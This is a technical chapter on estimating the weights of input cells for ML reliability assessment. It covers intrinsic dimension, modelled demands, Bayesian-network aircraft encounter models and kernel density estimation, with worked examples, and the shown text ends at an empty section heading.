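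Pixel count itself is therefore not the obstacle. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images and found that images with a higher intrinsic dimension required more training data for the same accuracy, while enlarging the images made almost no difference. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) is closer to the problem of estimating cell weights, because it concerns networks that learn a distribution instead of a set of labels. Its image generators came closer to the real images when the data had an intrinsic dimension of 10 than when it was 100, and the gap remained with 10,000 training images.

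How much this helps depends on the dimension. The table gives the number of cells the surface would have if it were a flat cube with sides of length 1, divided as finely as the pixels are.

| Images | Cell side | Estimated dimension | Cells on the surface | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from neighbour distances | 0.3 | 7 to 13 | 5,000 to 6 million | 60,000 |
| MNIST digits 1 and 9, from a diffusion model | 0.3 | 66 and 152 | $3\times10^{34}$ and $3\times10^{79}$ | 60,000 for all digits |
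| CIFAR-10, from neighbour distances | 0.1 | 13 to 26 | $10^{13}$ to $10^{26}$ | 50,000 |

On the lowest estimates, MNIST has more images than cells, but CIFAR-10 still has at least 200 million cells per image. All these cell counts are probably too low, because a real surface bends through pixel space and crosses many more cells than a flat one lined up with the grid.

The much higher MNIST figures come from a method introduced in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022). A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. If someone adds a little noise to a real image, the model's correction points back towards the surface of real images, at right angles to it. The dimension of the surface is the number of pixels minus the number of independent directions among such corrections. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using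 Diffusion Models* (2025) cites results of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the earlier maximum-likelihood figures as severe underestimates.

Both kinds of estimate can have large errors. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested them on synthetic data of known dimension. On data with 900 dimensions, two methods based on neighbours were off by more than 800. The method that counts correction directions was off by almost 3,000 on average on data with true dimensions of 10, 80 and 200 in a 3,072-dimensional space. This must be an overestimate, because an underestimate could be off by at most 200. Osada's own variant was off by about 5 on the same data, though it also depends on a well-trained diffusion model.

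*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) lists results from eight estimators for 6,742 images of the digit 1. The estimates range from 7.9 to 84.7, while the expected dimension is 8 to 11. In the paper's experiments, noise raised the estimates, and most methods underestimated the true dimension when it was high.

The disagreement may be partly about how much detail counts. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports that other researchers have compressed MNIST digits to as few as five numbers and still reconstructed them accurately. Five numbers can describe a digit's overall shape, but presumably not every irregularity along the edge of a stroke, and each irregularity adds a dimension. These irregularities matter in a pixel grid, because slight shifts in many pixels almost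 always carry some pixel across a cell boundary, but an assessor who builds cells from the compressed numbers can ignore them.

Shrinking the images helps only a little. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found that the estimated dimension of MNIST falls slightly more slowly than the number of pixels, and that pictures of clothing reduced to 12 by 12 pixels still had a dimension of about 40.

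Even with an exact figure for the dimension, the assessor would not know where the surface lies, and so could not separate the cells that will fill from the cells full of static. The dimension also varies from image to image. When Osada ranked photographs by estimated dimension, plain backgrounds and single objects ranked low, and dense textures and clutter ranked high. A log of street scenes is therefore likely to cover empty roads much better than crowded junctions.

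### Coarser cells with a model of the variation inside them

One way out is to give up small cells. Zhao defines the operational profile over *modelled demands*, where a modelled demand is the smallest unit of use that the assessor chooses to distinguish. It could be "a customer disputes a charge" or "a stop sign at dusk". A second distribution, $K_u(x \mid d)$, describes how often the users $u$ express the modelled demand $d$ as the concrete input $x$. Writing $q(x)$ for the probability that the system fails on $x$, the failure probability per demand becomes

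$$\lambda = \sum_d P_u(d)\,\lambda_d, \qquad \lambda_d = \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\,q(x).$$

This is the cell formula again, with modelled demands as the cells. For images, an integral replaces the inner sum.

Coarser cells make counting work again. With 500 modelled demands, 50,000 independent logged demands are enough to reduce the bound on the summed error in the shares to 0.1. The Good–Turing estimate also becomes useful, because most logged demands share a cell with others, and the proportion that are alone in their cells indicates how much use the list of modelled demands has missed.

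Coarser cells make $\lambda_d$ harder to estimate. Zhao and colleagues could assume a uniform distribution inside their very small cells, but that assumption is unreasonable for a cell containing all wordings of a billing complaint. Some wordings are more common than others, and wording can affect accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. As Zhao notes, that result doesn't show how often such variation causes failures in use, which depends on the formats users choose.

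Suppose customers type 90% of billing complaints and paste the other 10% from scanned letters, and the system fails on 2% of the typed complaints and 30% of the pasted ones. The failure rate on billing complaints is then $\lambda_d = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$. An assessor who tests only typed complaints would estimate 0.02, and one who tests equal numbers of both would estimate 0.16. If pasting later becomes more common, $\lambda_d$ rises even if billing complaints remain the same share of inputs. Updating only the weights, as the bus company did after buying the delivery fleet's vehicles, would then not be enough.

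To justify $K_u$, the assessor has to show that its variations preserve the demand, so that the same answers remain acceptable, and that their frequencies match real use. Zhao warns that closeness in pixel values or in a network's internal representation doesn't establish that the demand is preserved. For example, "Refund the second charge" and "refund the second charger" differ by one letter but require different actions. For the frequencies, Zhao suggests looking at how users have edited their requests, collecting naturally occurring alternatives, and asking people to phrase a request themselves. If the frequencies remain uncertain, the assessor can take the worst result over a set of plausible distributions.

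This leaves a smaller estimation problem inside each cell. That problem is easier in one respect, because the assessor can generate as many variations of a demand as the testing budget allows. But the variations reflect the method used to generate them. A language model asked for a hundred paraphrases of a complaint will probably include few of the misspellings and omissions found in real customers' complaints.

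Zhao also warns against counting the same variation twice. Suppose 20% of the stop-sign images in operation are blurred, and the classifier fails on 1% of sharp images and 6% of blurred ones. The correct failure probability is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.06 = 0.02$. Test images drawn from the operational log already have the right proportion of blur. If an assessor then blurs a random 20% of them to account for variation within the demand, 36% of the test images are blurred and the estimate rises to 0.028, which is 40% too high. The extra blurring would be right for a test set of clean studio photographs.

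Zhao presents modelled demands as part of a research agenda that, he says, has yet to be validated as a whole. The obvious test is to fit a profile and a within-demand distribution to one period and check whether they predict the failures in the next. Until someone runs that test, the main argument for modelled demands is that the fine grid can't work for images.

### Factorised counts: the airspace encounter models

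Another approach keeps a large number of cells but doesn't count each one separately. Any joint probability is a product of conditional probabilities. For three variables,

$$P(a,b,c) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid a,b).$$

This factorisation always holds, but it reduces the number of probabilities to estimate only if we assume that some variables don't matter once others are known. If $c$ depends on $b$ but not directly on $a$, a smaller table for $P(c \mid b)$ can replace the one for $P(c \mid a,b)$. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of such assumptions, with an arrow into each variable from every variable that its table conditions on.

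Aviation engineers have long worked this way because they face a similar problem. Before regulators approve a collision-warning system for pilots, its developers simulate millions of close encounters between aircraft in realistic proportions. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues built such a profile at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). They used nine months of data from more than 120 radars, covering about 21.2 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned transponder codes and 2.9 million by aircraft using the shared code for visual flight. Lincoln Laboratory extracted about 427,000 encounters from tracks of this kind.

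The variables describing each encounter include airspeed, approach angle, vertical rate, turn rate, and how far apart the aircraft are when they pass. Kochenderfer and colleagues divided the continuous variables into intervals at chosen cut points. Altitude, for example, has five layers, the lowest covering 1,000–3,000 feet above the ground and the highest covering everything above about 29,000 feet. One table holds the counts of each airspace class within each altitude layer. To decide which arrows to draw, the team compared candidate networks and used Bayesian model selection to choose the one that best represented the correlations in the radar data.

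A related family of models covers single aircraft that don't coordinate with others. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) lists seven variables for them: geographic domain, airspace class, altitude layer, velocity, acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. Airspace class has four values: B, C, D and "other".

Suppose each of the seven variables had six intervals. The full grid would have $6^7 = 279{,}936$ cells. Suppose also that the first variable has no arrows into it, the second has one, and each of the other five has two. Each variable needs five free probabilities for every combination of intervals of the variables that point to it. The factorised form therefore needs $5 + 6\times5 + 5\times(36\times5) = 935$ free probabilities, about 300 times fewer than the full grid.

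The saving is much larger for movement over time. The encounter models cover about a minute before the aircraft are closest. If acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate have six intervals each, there are 216 possible states at any moment and $216^{60}$, or about $10^{140}$, possible sequences over 60 one-second steps. As with images, that is far too many to count separately. The models instead use a second network, which gives the probabilities for the next time step from the values at the current one. This takes at most $216 \times 215 = 46{,}440$ free probabilities, even without further factorisation. Every second of recorded flight adds a count to these tables, and the visual-flight hours alone contain about 10 billion seconds. However, neighbouring seconds are far from independent, and the radars updated only every 5 or 12 seconds.

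The simulation generates a flight path by drawing a starting state from the first network and then applying the second repeatedly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) still describes this pair of networks as a common design. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* describes all its models of crewed aircraft as Bayesian networks fitted to data from radar or other tracking systems. The networks give only an interval for each variable, so the simulation also has to draw an exact value within it. Factorised cells therefore need an assumption about the variation inside them, as modelled demands do.

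Most simulated sequences never occurred in the radar data, but they have a positive probability because each of their steps occurred in some other flight. Factorisation fills empty cells in this way, and to some extent it also separates plausible cells from implausible ones. Class B airspace surrounds the busiest US airports and generally ends at about 10,000 feet, so a table of airspace class by altitude layer gives almost no probability to Class B at 30,000 feet. Multiplying separate counts for class and altitude would make that combination look quite ordinary.

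### When the independence assumption is false

A false independence assumption distorts estimates most for rare combinations. Suppose that in winter 7% of a fleet's images come from night driving and 1% show snow, and that half of the snow images are taken at night, before the ploughs have been out. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 0.07% for snow at night, but the actual share is 0.5%, about seven times higher.

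| | True share | Share if night and snow were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no snow | 0.925 | 0.9207 |
| Night, no snow | 0.065 | 0.0693 |
| Day, snow | 0.005 | 0.0093 |
| Night, snow | 0.005 | 0.0007 |

The factorised profile gives snowy nights a probability seven times too low, even though its totals for night and for snow are right and its total variation distance from the truth is less than 0.01. If the classifier fails on 40% of snowy-night images, they contribute 0.002 to the failure probability per demand, but the factorised profile puts their contribution at 0.00028.

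The errors multiply with more variables. Suppose a dirty lens, low sun and a wet road each affect 1% of images. If they were independent, one image in a million would have all three. If 30% of the images with a dirty lens also have a wet road, and 30% of those also have low sun, the figure is 900 in a million. A classifier is most likely to fail on combinations like this, so wrongly assuming independence usually makes the system look safer than it is.

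A log can reveal a false independence assumption for pairs of conditions. In 1,000 winter images, the independent model predicts 0.7 images of snowy nights, while the true average is five. Under that model, the probability of seeing five or more is about 0.1%. For a combination that occurs once in a million images, the same log has no examples to check the prediction against. Choosing the network from data doesn't fully solve this, because model selection keeps an arrow only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra probabilities it requires, and a dependence that appears in only a handful of records may not improve the fit enough.

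Lincoln Laboratory met the problem when modelling how two aircraft react to each other. If neither is in contact with air traffic control, one can treat them as meeting by chance and their paths as independent. Most samples from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace-Encounter-Models/em-model-manned-bayes*, the published software for the crewed-aircraft models, are single tracks of this kind, which users have to combine into encounters. But if a controller is talking to at least one of the aircraft and both have transponders, the controller has probably already told a pilot to turn or climb. The two paths are then related, and multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong mix of encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues built their correlated model for these cases.

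Modelling each second from the one before also assumes that the next values depend only on the current ones. If a turning aircraft has a 95% chance of still turning a second later, however long it has been turning, then 4.6% of turns last at least another minute. Pilots stop turning when they reach the heading they want, so such a model can get the length of manoeuvres wrong even if every one-second probability is correct.

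Factorisation also can't supply values that the log never contained. The radar-based model in *Applicability and Surrogacy* has a floor of 500 feet above the ground, because position errors in the radar data make lower tracks unreliable. Multiplying conditional probabilities from its tables therefore can't produce a helicopter track at 200 feet. Models fitted to data from the OpenSky Network, another source of flight tracks, go down to 50 feet. Kochenderfer and colleagues similarly warn that drones were almost absent from the airspace when they collected their data, and may climb and turn at different rates.

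For road images, an assessor could factorise over weather, light, type of road and type of sign, and treat each combination as a modelled demand. That seems the most practical use of counts for a camera-based system, provided that someone can name the variables that matter and label the log with them. An assessor who has only the pixels, and no list of such variables, has to assume instead that inputs close to a logged demand are more probable than inputs far from all of them.

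## Kernel density estimation of cell probabilities

Kernel density estimation turns this assumption about closeness into a formula. The assessor places a small smooth bump of probability on each logged demand and averages the bumps. A cell close to many logged demands gets a substantial probability even if none of them fell inside it.

For $n$ logged demands $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with $d$ coordinates each, the estimated density at a point $x$ is

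$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right).$$

The *kernel* $K$ is the shape of the bump, and the *bandwidth* $h$ is its width. The usual kernel is the Gaussian bell curve, $K(u) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} e^{-\|u\|^2/2}$. Stretching a bump by a factor of $h$ in $d$ directions multiplies the volume under it by $h^d$, so the formula divides its height by $h^d$ to keep the total probability at 1.

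Zhao and colleagues print the factor as $1/(nh)$, which is correct only in one dimension. In two dimensions with a bandwidth of 0.2, the cell probabilities would add up to 0.2 instead of 1, and the failure probability per demand would be a fifth of its correct value. Standard software uses the right factor, so this is probably a notation error, but anyone who programs the formula from the paper will need to correct it.

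Suppose three traffic-sign images have brightness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bandwidth is 0.1. The estimated density at brightness 0.25 is 2.35. A cell from 0.24 to 0.26 has a width of 0.02, so its estimated probability is about 0.047, although it contains none of the three images. A cell of the same width around 0.5 is also empty, but the nearest images are two bandwidths away, so its estimated probability is 0.0075.

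### From the density to a cell weight

Zhao and colleagues estimate each cell's probability by multiplying the density at its centre by its volume. This works well if the bumps are much wider than the cells. If the bandwidth equals the side of the cell, a bump in the middle of a cell contributes 4% too much in one dimension and 39% too much in eight. If the bumps are narrower than the cells, the estimated probability can exceed 1.

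With a Gaussian kernel the assessor can avoid this approximation. If cell $i$ extends from $a_k$ to $b_k$ in coordinate $k$, its exact probability under the estimated density is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \prod_{k=1}^{d} \left[ \Phi\!\left(\frac{b_k - X_{jk}}{h}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_k - X_{jk}}{h}\right) \right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This takes only a little more computing than the value at the centre.

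Chen (2017) notes in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* that the choice of kernel makes little difference to the overall error. It makes a large difference to cells far from all the data. Some kernels are zero beyond one bandwidth, so they give these cells zero probability. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, but six bandwidths from its centre it has fallen to about a hundred-millionth of its peak. If a log contains no snowy images and such images would look very different from the rest, the estimated probability of snow depends almost entirely on the kernel's shape, which the assessor chose for convenience. In that case, the upper bound of $3/n$ from counting is a better guide.

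### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth matters much more than the choice of kernel. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with 1,000 draws from a distribution that has five narrow peaks on top of a broad hump. A bandwidth of 0.05 shows the peaks reasonably well, while 0.005 gives a jagged line and 0.5 smooths the peaks away.

The quickest way to choose is a *rule of thumb*, which gives the bandwidth that would be best if the profile were a normal distribution. If every coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ (the assessor can rescale them first), the rule is

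$$h = \sigma \left( \frac{4}{(d+2)\,n} \right)^{1/(d+4)},$$

or about $1.06\,\sigma n^{-1/5}$ in one dimension. Sheather (2004) traces the idea to work on histograms in the late 1970s and credits the statistician Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook with making it popular for kernel estimates.

The rule works badly when the data form separate clusters. Suppose half of 1,000 images are night scenes with brightness around 0.2 and half are day scenes around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. The overall standard deviation is 0.30, mostly because the groups are far apart, so the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.08, compared with 0.015 for either group alone. The wider bandwidth would assign a good deal of probability to twilight scenes, which hardly ever occur.

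*Cross-validation* doesn't assume a shape. The aim is to minimise the integrated squared error, which expands to

$$\int (\hat f - f)^2 = \int \hat f^2 - 2\int \hat f f + \int f^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the bandwidth. The middle term contains the average value of $\hat f$ at a new demand. The assessor can estimate this average by leaving out each logged demand in turn, fitting the density to the others, and evaluating it at the one left out. If the demands weren't left out, narrower bumps would always look better, because each demand sits at the peak of its own bump. The assessor calculates the score for a range of bandwidths and picks the bandwidth with the lowest score.

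*Density Estimation* reports a theorem that, for any bounded density, the bandwidth chosen by cross-validation does as well as the best possible one once the sample is large enough. It also notes that cross-validation can fail when the data contain ties, by choosing a bandwidth of zero. Video frames cause a milder version of this problem, because very narrow bumps predict a left-out frame well from the frame next to it. It is better to leave out whole trips instead of single frames, as with the Good–Turing estimate.

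A single bandwidth makes every bump round. If two coordinates rise and fall together, as brightness and contrast might, the data form a narrow diagonal band, and round bumps put probability outside it. Replacing $h^2$ with a matrix $H$ allows stretched and tilted bumps. Duong (2005) found that methods for choosing an unrestricted matrix performed well in a wide range of situations. The matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which is 3 in two dimensions, 136 in 16, and 307,720 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

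The bandwidth can also vary across the input space, with wide kernels where demands are sparse and narrow ones where they are dense. This suits a profile with many demands near the centre and few at the extremes, but the assessor then has to choose many bandwidths instead of one.

### Bias and variance

The average of $\hat f(x)$ over all possible logs is the true density smoothed by the kernel. Substituting $u = (x-t)/h$ and expanding $f$ around $x$ gives

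$$\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] = \int \frac{1}{h^d} K\!\left(\frac{x-t}{h}\right) f(t)\,dt = \int K(u)\, f(x - hu)\,du \approx f(x) + \frac{h^2}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_k^2}(x).$$

The term in $h$ disappears because the kernel is symmetric. The remaining bias is proportional to $h^2$ and to the curvature of the density, so the estimate is too low at peaks, where the curvature is negative, and too high in valleys, where it is positive. Smoothing therefore moves estimated probability from the most frequently visited cells to their less visited neighbours.

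For the variance, $\hat f(x)$ is an average of $n$ independent bump heights, so its variance is that of a single height divided by $n$. The same substitution gives

$$\mathbb{V}[\hat f(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n h^{2d}} \int K^2\!\left(\frac{x-t}{h}\right) f(t)\,dt \approx \frac{f(x)}{n h^d} \int K^2(u)\,du .$$

Roughly $n h^d f(x)$ logged demands fall within a box of side $h$ around $x$. The relative error is therefore about one over the square root of this count, as for raw shares, but the count now covers a neighbourhood instead of one cell.

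Halving the bandwidth divides the squared bias by 16 and multiplies the variance by $2^d$. The mean squared error, which is the sum of squared bias and variance, is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$. At the best bandwidth, the squared bias, averaged over the input space, is $d/4$ times the variance, so bias is the larger part of the error in more than four dimensions.

### The two-dimensional example

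The worked example in Zhao and colleagues' paper comes from a public challenge by Siemens Mobility, the rail and transport business of Siemens. An unknown distribution generates labelled points in the unit square. The challenge is to train a classifier on these points and then state an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next one. The points could represent traffic lights, where labelling red as green is more dangerous than the reverse.

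Training points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues use cells with a side of 0.004. That makes $250 \times 250 = 62{,}500$ cells, each with an area of 0.000016. They fit a Gaussian kernel density estimate and use cross-validation to choose a bandwidth of 0.2 from a grid of candidates.

This bandwidth is 50 times the side of a cell. The circle within one bandwidth of a logged point covers about 7,850 cells, or an eighth of the square, but contains only 39% of that point's bump. When a logged point is 0.2 from a cell, its contributions to that cell and to the next one along differ by about 2%. Neighbouring cells therefore get nearly the same weight, however the data vary at that scale. The 62,500 weights contain far fewer separate pieces of information, and their errors are strongly correlated.

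Whether this matters depends on how smooth the true profile is. Suppose 10% of demands fall in a vertical stripe five cells wide down the middle of the square, and the rest are spread evenly over the whole square. The stripe's true probability is 11.8%. A kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.2 gives it 2.5%, even with unlimited data and after rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. A classifier is most likely to make mistakes at the boundary between red and green, so if that boundary runs down the stripe, the estimated failure probability is much too low. In the Siemens data, misclassifications tend to happen near the middle of the square, where the density is also highest.

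The bandwidth of 0.2 also looks large compared with the rule of thumb, which gives 0.09 for 1,000 points spread evenly over the square and would give 0.2 only for about nine points. The rule and cross-validation needn't agree, but the gap is large enough to justify recalculating the failure probability with a narrower bandwidth to see how much it changes.

### Probability lost over the edge

A bump near the edge of the input space extends beyond it. No demand can fall there, so that part of the bump is lost to the cells. For data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the average share of a Gaussian bump that stays inside is about

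$$1 - \frac{2h}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1 - 0.8h,$$

which is 0.84 for a bandwidth of 0.2. In the unit square the share is $0.84^2 \approx 0.71$, so 29% of the probability falls outside. The weights of the 62,500 cells would add up to 0.71, and the failure probability per demand would be 29% too low if every cell had the same failure probability. This is a calculation for evenly spread data, not a measurement of what happened in the Siemens example. Less would leak there, since the points are densest near the middle, and the software may correct for it.

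The loss grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With the same bandwidth and evenly spread data, 75% of the probability falls outside the allowed range in eight dimensions and 94% in 16. The loss is even larger for images, because many pixels are exactly black. A pixel at the end of its range loses half of its bump's probability, so an image with 600 black pixels keeps at most $1/2^{600}$ of its probability, or about $10^{-181}$.

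The simplest correction is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights. The weights then add up to 1, but their proportions are still wrong, and a uniform density would appear to peak at the centre. If the true density is 1 everywhere in the square and the bandwidth is 0.2, the rescaled estimate is 1.38 at the centre, 0.70 at the middle of an edge and 0.35 in a corner.

A better method is reflection, in which the assessor adds mirror images of the data across each edge and corner. The mirror images replace the probability that leaks out of the square. For a flat profile, this removes the error completely. *Density Estimation* lists three other remedies: transforming the data, using special kernels near the boundary, and local likelihood, which fits a simple curve around each point. The bias near a boundary is proportional to $h$, as the notes and Chen both describe it, only if the estimate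 allows for the missing part of each bump. Without this correction, the estimate at an edge is about half the true density, however narrow the bumps are.

### What a bootstrap interval covers

Zhao and colleagues estimate the variance of each cell probability with the *bootstrap*. They draw $n$ points at random from the logged points, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They fit a new density to this sample, repeat this many times, and take the variance of the resulting densities at the cell's centre. Multiplying this variance by the square of the cell's volume gives the variance of the cell's probability.

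The bootstrap shows how much the estimate would vary from one log to another, but not its bias. Every refitted density uses the same bandwidth, so it smooths the data the same way. If the original estimate is too low at a peak, the refitted ones are also too low there, and they agree closely with each other. A bootstrap interval therefore covers the smoothed density $\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]$, as Chen stresses, and can miss the true density.

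With the best bandwidth in $d$ dimensions, the squared bias is $d/4$ times the variance. At a point with this ratio, a nominal 95% interval contains the true density roughly 89% of the time in two dimensions, 71% in eight and 48% in 16. Coverage is far worse at an uncorrected edge. With 1,000 evenly spread points and a bandwidth of 0.2, the interval at the middle of an edge runs from about 0.44 to 0.55, but the true density is 1. A larger log would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

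One remedy is to use narrower bumps than the mean squared error alone would justify, so that the bias becomes small compared with the variance. Another is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Doubling the bandwidth makes the bias four times as large, so a third of the difference between the two estimates is an estimate of the original bias. This gives the corrected density

$$\tilde f(x) = \tfrac{4}{3} \hat f_h(x) - \tfrac{1}{3} \hat f_{2h}(x).$$

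Chen describes a related method that corrects the estimate using the curvature of the estimated density, then bootstraps the corrected estimate. The resulting intervals are wider but have the right coverage in large samples.

Alternatively, the assessor can accept the smoothed density as the target. It describes the profile of demands after adding random noise with standard deviation $h$ to every coordinate. If $h$ is about the size of real sensor noise, a failure probability for these noisy demands may be as useful as the original one. In the Siemens example, however, the noise would move each point by about 0.2 in each direction, enough to push many points from the red region into the green one.

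### The cost of extra dimensions

With the best bandwidth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. (Chen's tutorial prints the exponent as $-2/(4+d)$, but its bias and variance formulas imply $-4/(4+d)$.) Cutting the mean squared error tenfold therefore requires $10^{(4+d)/4}$ times as much data, which is about 32 times as much in two dimensions, 1,000 times in eight and 100,000 times in 16.

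*Density Estimation* states that no estimator has a faster rate of convergence for every density with bounded second derivatives. Counting demands in cells converges more slowly. Its mean squared error shrinks only as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, even with the best cell size for estimating the density, so cutting that error tenfold takes 100 times as much data in two dimensions and 100,000 times as much in eight.

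A rate says how fast the error falls but not how large it is to begin with. Silverman's textbook therefore considers a concrete task, which is to estimate the peak of a $d$-dimensional standard normal distribution with a relative mean squared error below 0.1. The typical error is then about 30%. For a Gaussian kernel the relative mean squared error at the peak is exactly

$$\left(1 - (1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[ h^{-d} (2+h^2)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d} \right],$$

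and minimising this over $h$ gives the number of points required. The table compares it with the approach in *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online course notes, which asks how many points would match the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension if only the rate mattered.

| Dimensions | Factor of extra data for a tenfold lower mean squared error | Points to match 100 in one dimension, from the rate alone | Points for the peak of a normal distribution |
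|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 251 | 19 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,585 | 223 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 63,096 | 43,700 |
| 16 | 100,000 | 100 million | 15 billion |

Silverman's table ends at ten dimensions, which require 842,000 points. The density is also easiest to estimate at its peak. Relative errors are much larger in the tails, where the rare demands are.

This happens because points in a high-dimensional space have no close neighbours. *The curse of dimensionality* gives a lower bound on the average distance from a new point to the nearest of $n$ others, all spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. For 1,000 points, the bound is 0.012 in two dimensions and 0.67 in 16. In 16 dimensions, a bump wide enough to reach a neighbour must extend across most of the cube, so it smooths away nearly all detail.

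Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, argued that this picture is too pessimistic. They found that much smaller samples are enough if one measures absolute error instead of squared error, and gave an example of a kernel density estimate in ten dimensions. Absolute error is more relevant to cell weights because half of its integral is the total variation distance. Even with absolute error, the required sample size still grows exponentially with dimension.

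They also argue that the trouble comes as much from a lack of full rank as from sparse data. Data lack full rank when some coordinates are combinations of others, as when a log records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The points then lie on a line in a two-dimensional space, and round bumps put most of their probability where no data can ever be. Removing the redundant coordinate solves this without any new data. For images, this seems the more promising way to look at the problem, since neighbouring pixels are rarely independent.

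The assessor can also simplify the problem by assuming some independence, as with the factorised counts for aircraft encounters. *Density Estimation* describes *forest density estimation*, which links pairs of variables in a network without loops. For 16 variables, this requires at most 15 two-dimensional densities plus the 16 one-dimensional ones. Like other factorised profiles, the resulting estimate is least reliable for rare combinations of conditions.

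### Data near a low-dimensional surface

An image drawn from a Gaussian bump in pixel space is the original digit with independent noise on every pixel. With 784 pixels and a bandwidth of 0.1, nearly all of the bump's probability lies at a distance of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from its centre. The estimate therefore gives almost all its probability to cells of noisy copies and very little to cells that contain a new, clean digit.

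If the images lie exactly on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are pixels, a density in pixel space doesn't exist, because it would have to be infinite on the surface and zero elsewhere. Cross-validation then gives a bandwidth of zero. The usual fix is to measure density per unit of area on the surface by dividing by $h^{d'}$ instead of $h^d$, where $d'$ is the intrinsic dimension.

Kendrick (2025), in *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets*, proved that when the data lie on a $d'$-dimensional set, the mean squared error of a kernel density estimate from $n$ points shrinks as $n^{-4/(4+d')}$, however many coordinates the data have. Earlier work had shown this for smooth surfaces, and Kendrick extended it to sets with corners and crossings. In an experiment, each data point had three non-zero coordinates out of 5, 10 or 50. With samples of 100 to 10,000 points, the error fell in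 the same way in all three cases.

However, the same rate doesn't mean the estimates are equally useful. There are 19,600 ways to choose three coordinates out of 50, so even the largest sample had on average only about one point for every two choices. The true density is so low that an estimate of zero would also have a tiny mean squared error. If the samples were used to estimate cell weights, most cells would still be empty.

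Bae and Polonik (2026), in *Kernel smoothing on manifolds*, bounded the largest error anywhere on an unknown smooth surface, for any sample size. Their bound also depends on $d'$ rather than the number of pixels, and the assessor can use straight-line distances without knowing where the surface lies. The bound assumes that the surface has no edges, that every demand lies exactly on it, and that the density is positive everywhere. Its constants depend on the surface's curvature and size, which nobody knows for real images, so it doesn't give a usable error figure for a given log.

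A density per unit of area also can't go directly into the Zhao model, because multiplying it by a cell's volume doesn't give a probability. The assessor would need the area of the surface inside each cell, and so would have to know where the surface is.

An ordinary kernel density estimate, with the factor $h^d$, avoids this complication. Kunkel and Trabs (2025), in *On the minimax optimality of Flow Matching*, show that it also converges at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension, once one projects its probability back onto the surface. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A bound on this distance is a weak guarantee for small cells. If an estimate shifted every demand in the Siemens example by one cell, the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.004, but every demand would count towards the wrong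 cell.

How much the better rate helps depends on the intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues estimate this at 7 to 13 for MNIST, so a tenfold cut in the mean squared error takes between 560 and 18,000 times as much data. For CIFAR-10, they estimate 13 to 26, and the same cut takes between 18,000 and 32 million times as much. Zhao and colleagues first compress the images in the two datasets to 8 and 16 numbers, respectively, and fit a density to those instead of the pixels.

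### Faster computation

Computing a kernel density estimate directly means adding up the heights of $n$ bumps at every cell centre. With 62,500 cells and 10,000 logged demands, this takes 625 million heights, which a modern computer can compute in seconds, but a bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions takes 625 billion.

On a regular grid, the fast Fourier transform makes this much faster. The assessor counts the demands in each cell and then smooths the whole grid of counts in one operation, so the computing time hardly depends on the size of the log. This is ideal for the Siemens example, but it requires storing every cell, which is infeasible beyond a few dimensions.

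For data with many dimensions, Zhao and colleagues point to a 2019 method by Backurs, Indyk and Wagner. It stores the data in hash tables, so the time to evaluate the density at one point grows more slowly than the number of logged demands. This makes it practical to evaluate the density at selected cells even when the log is very large.

These methods approximate the same sum of bumps, so they leave its bias and variance unchanged and add a small approximation error. Faster computation reduces the statistical error only if it lets the assessor include more demands. In 16 dimensions, using ten times as many demands lowers the mean squared error by 37%.

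## Density estimates in the latent space of an autoencoder

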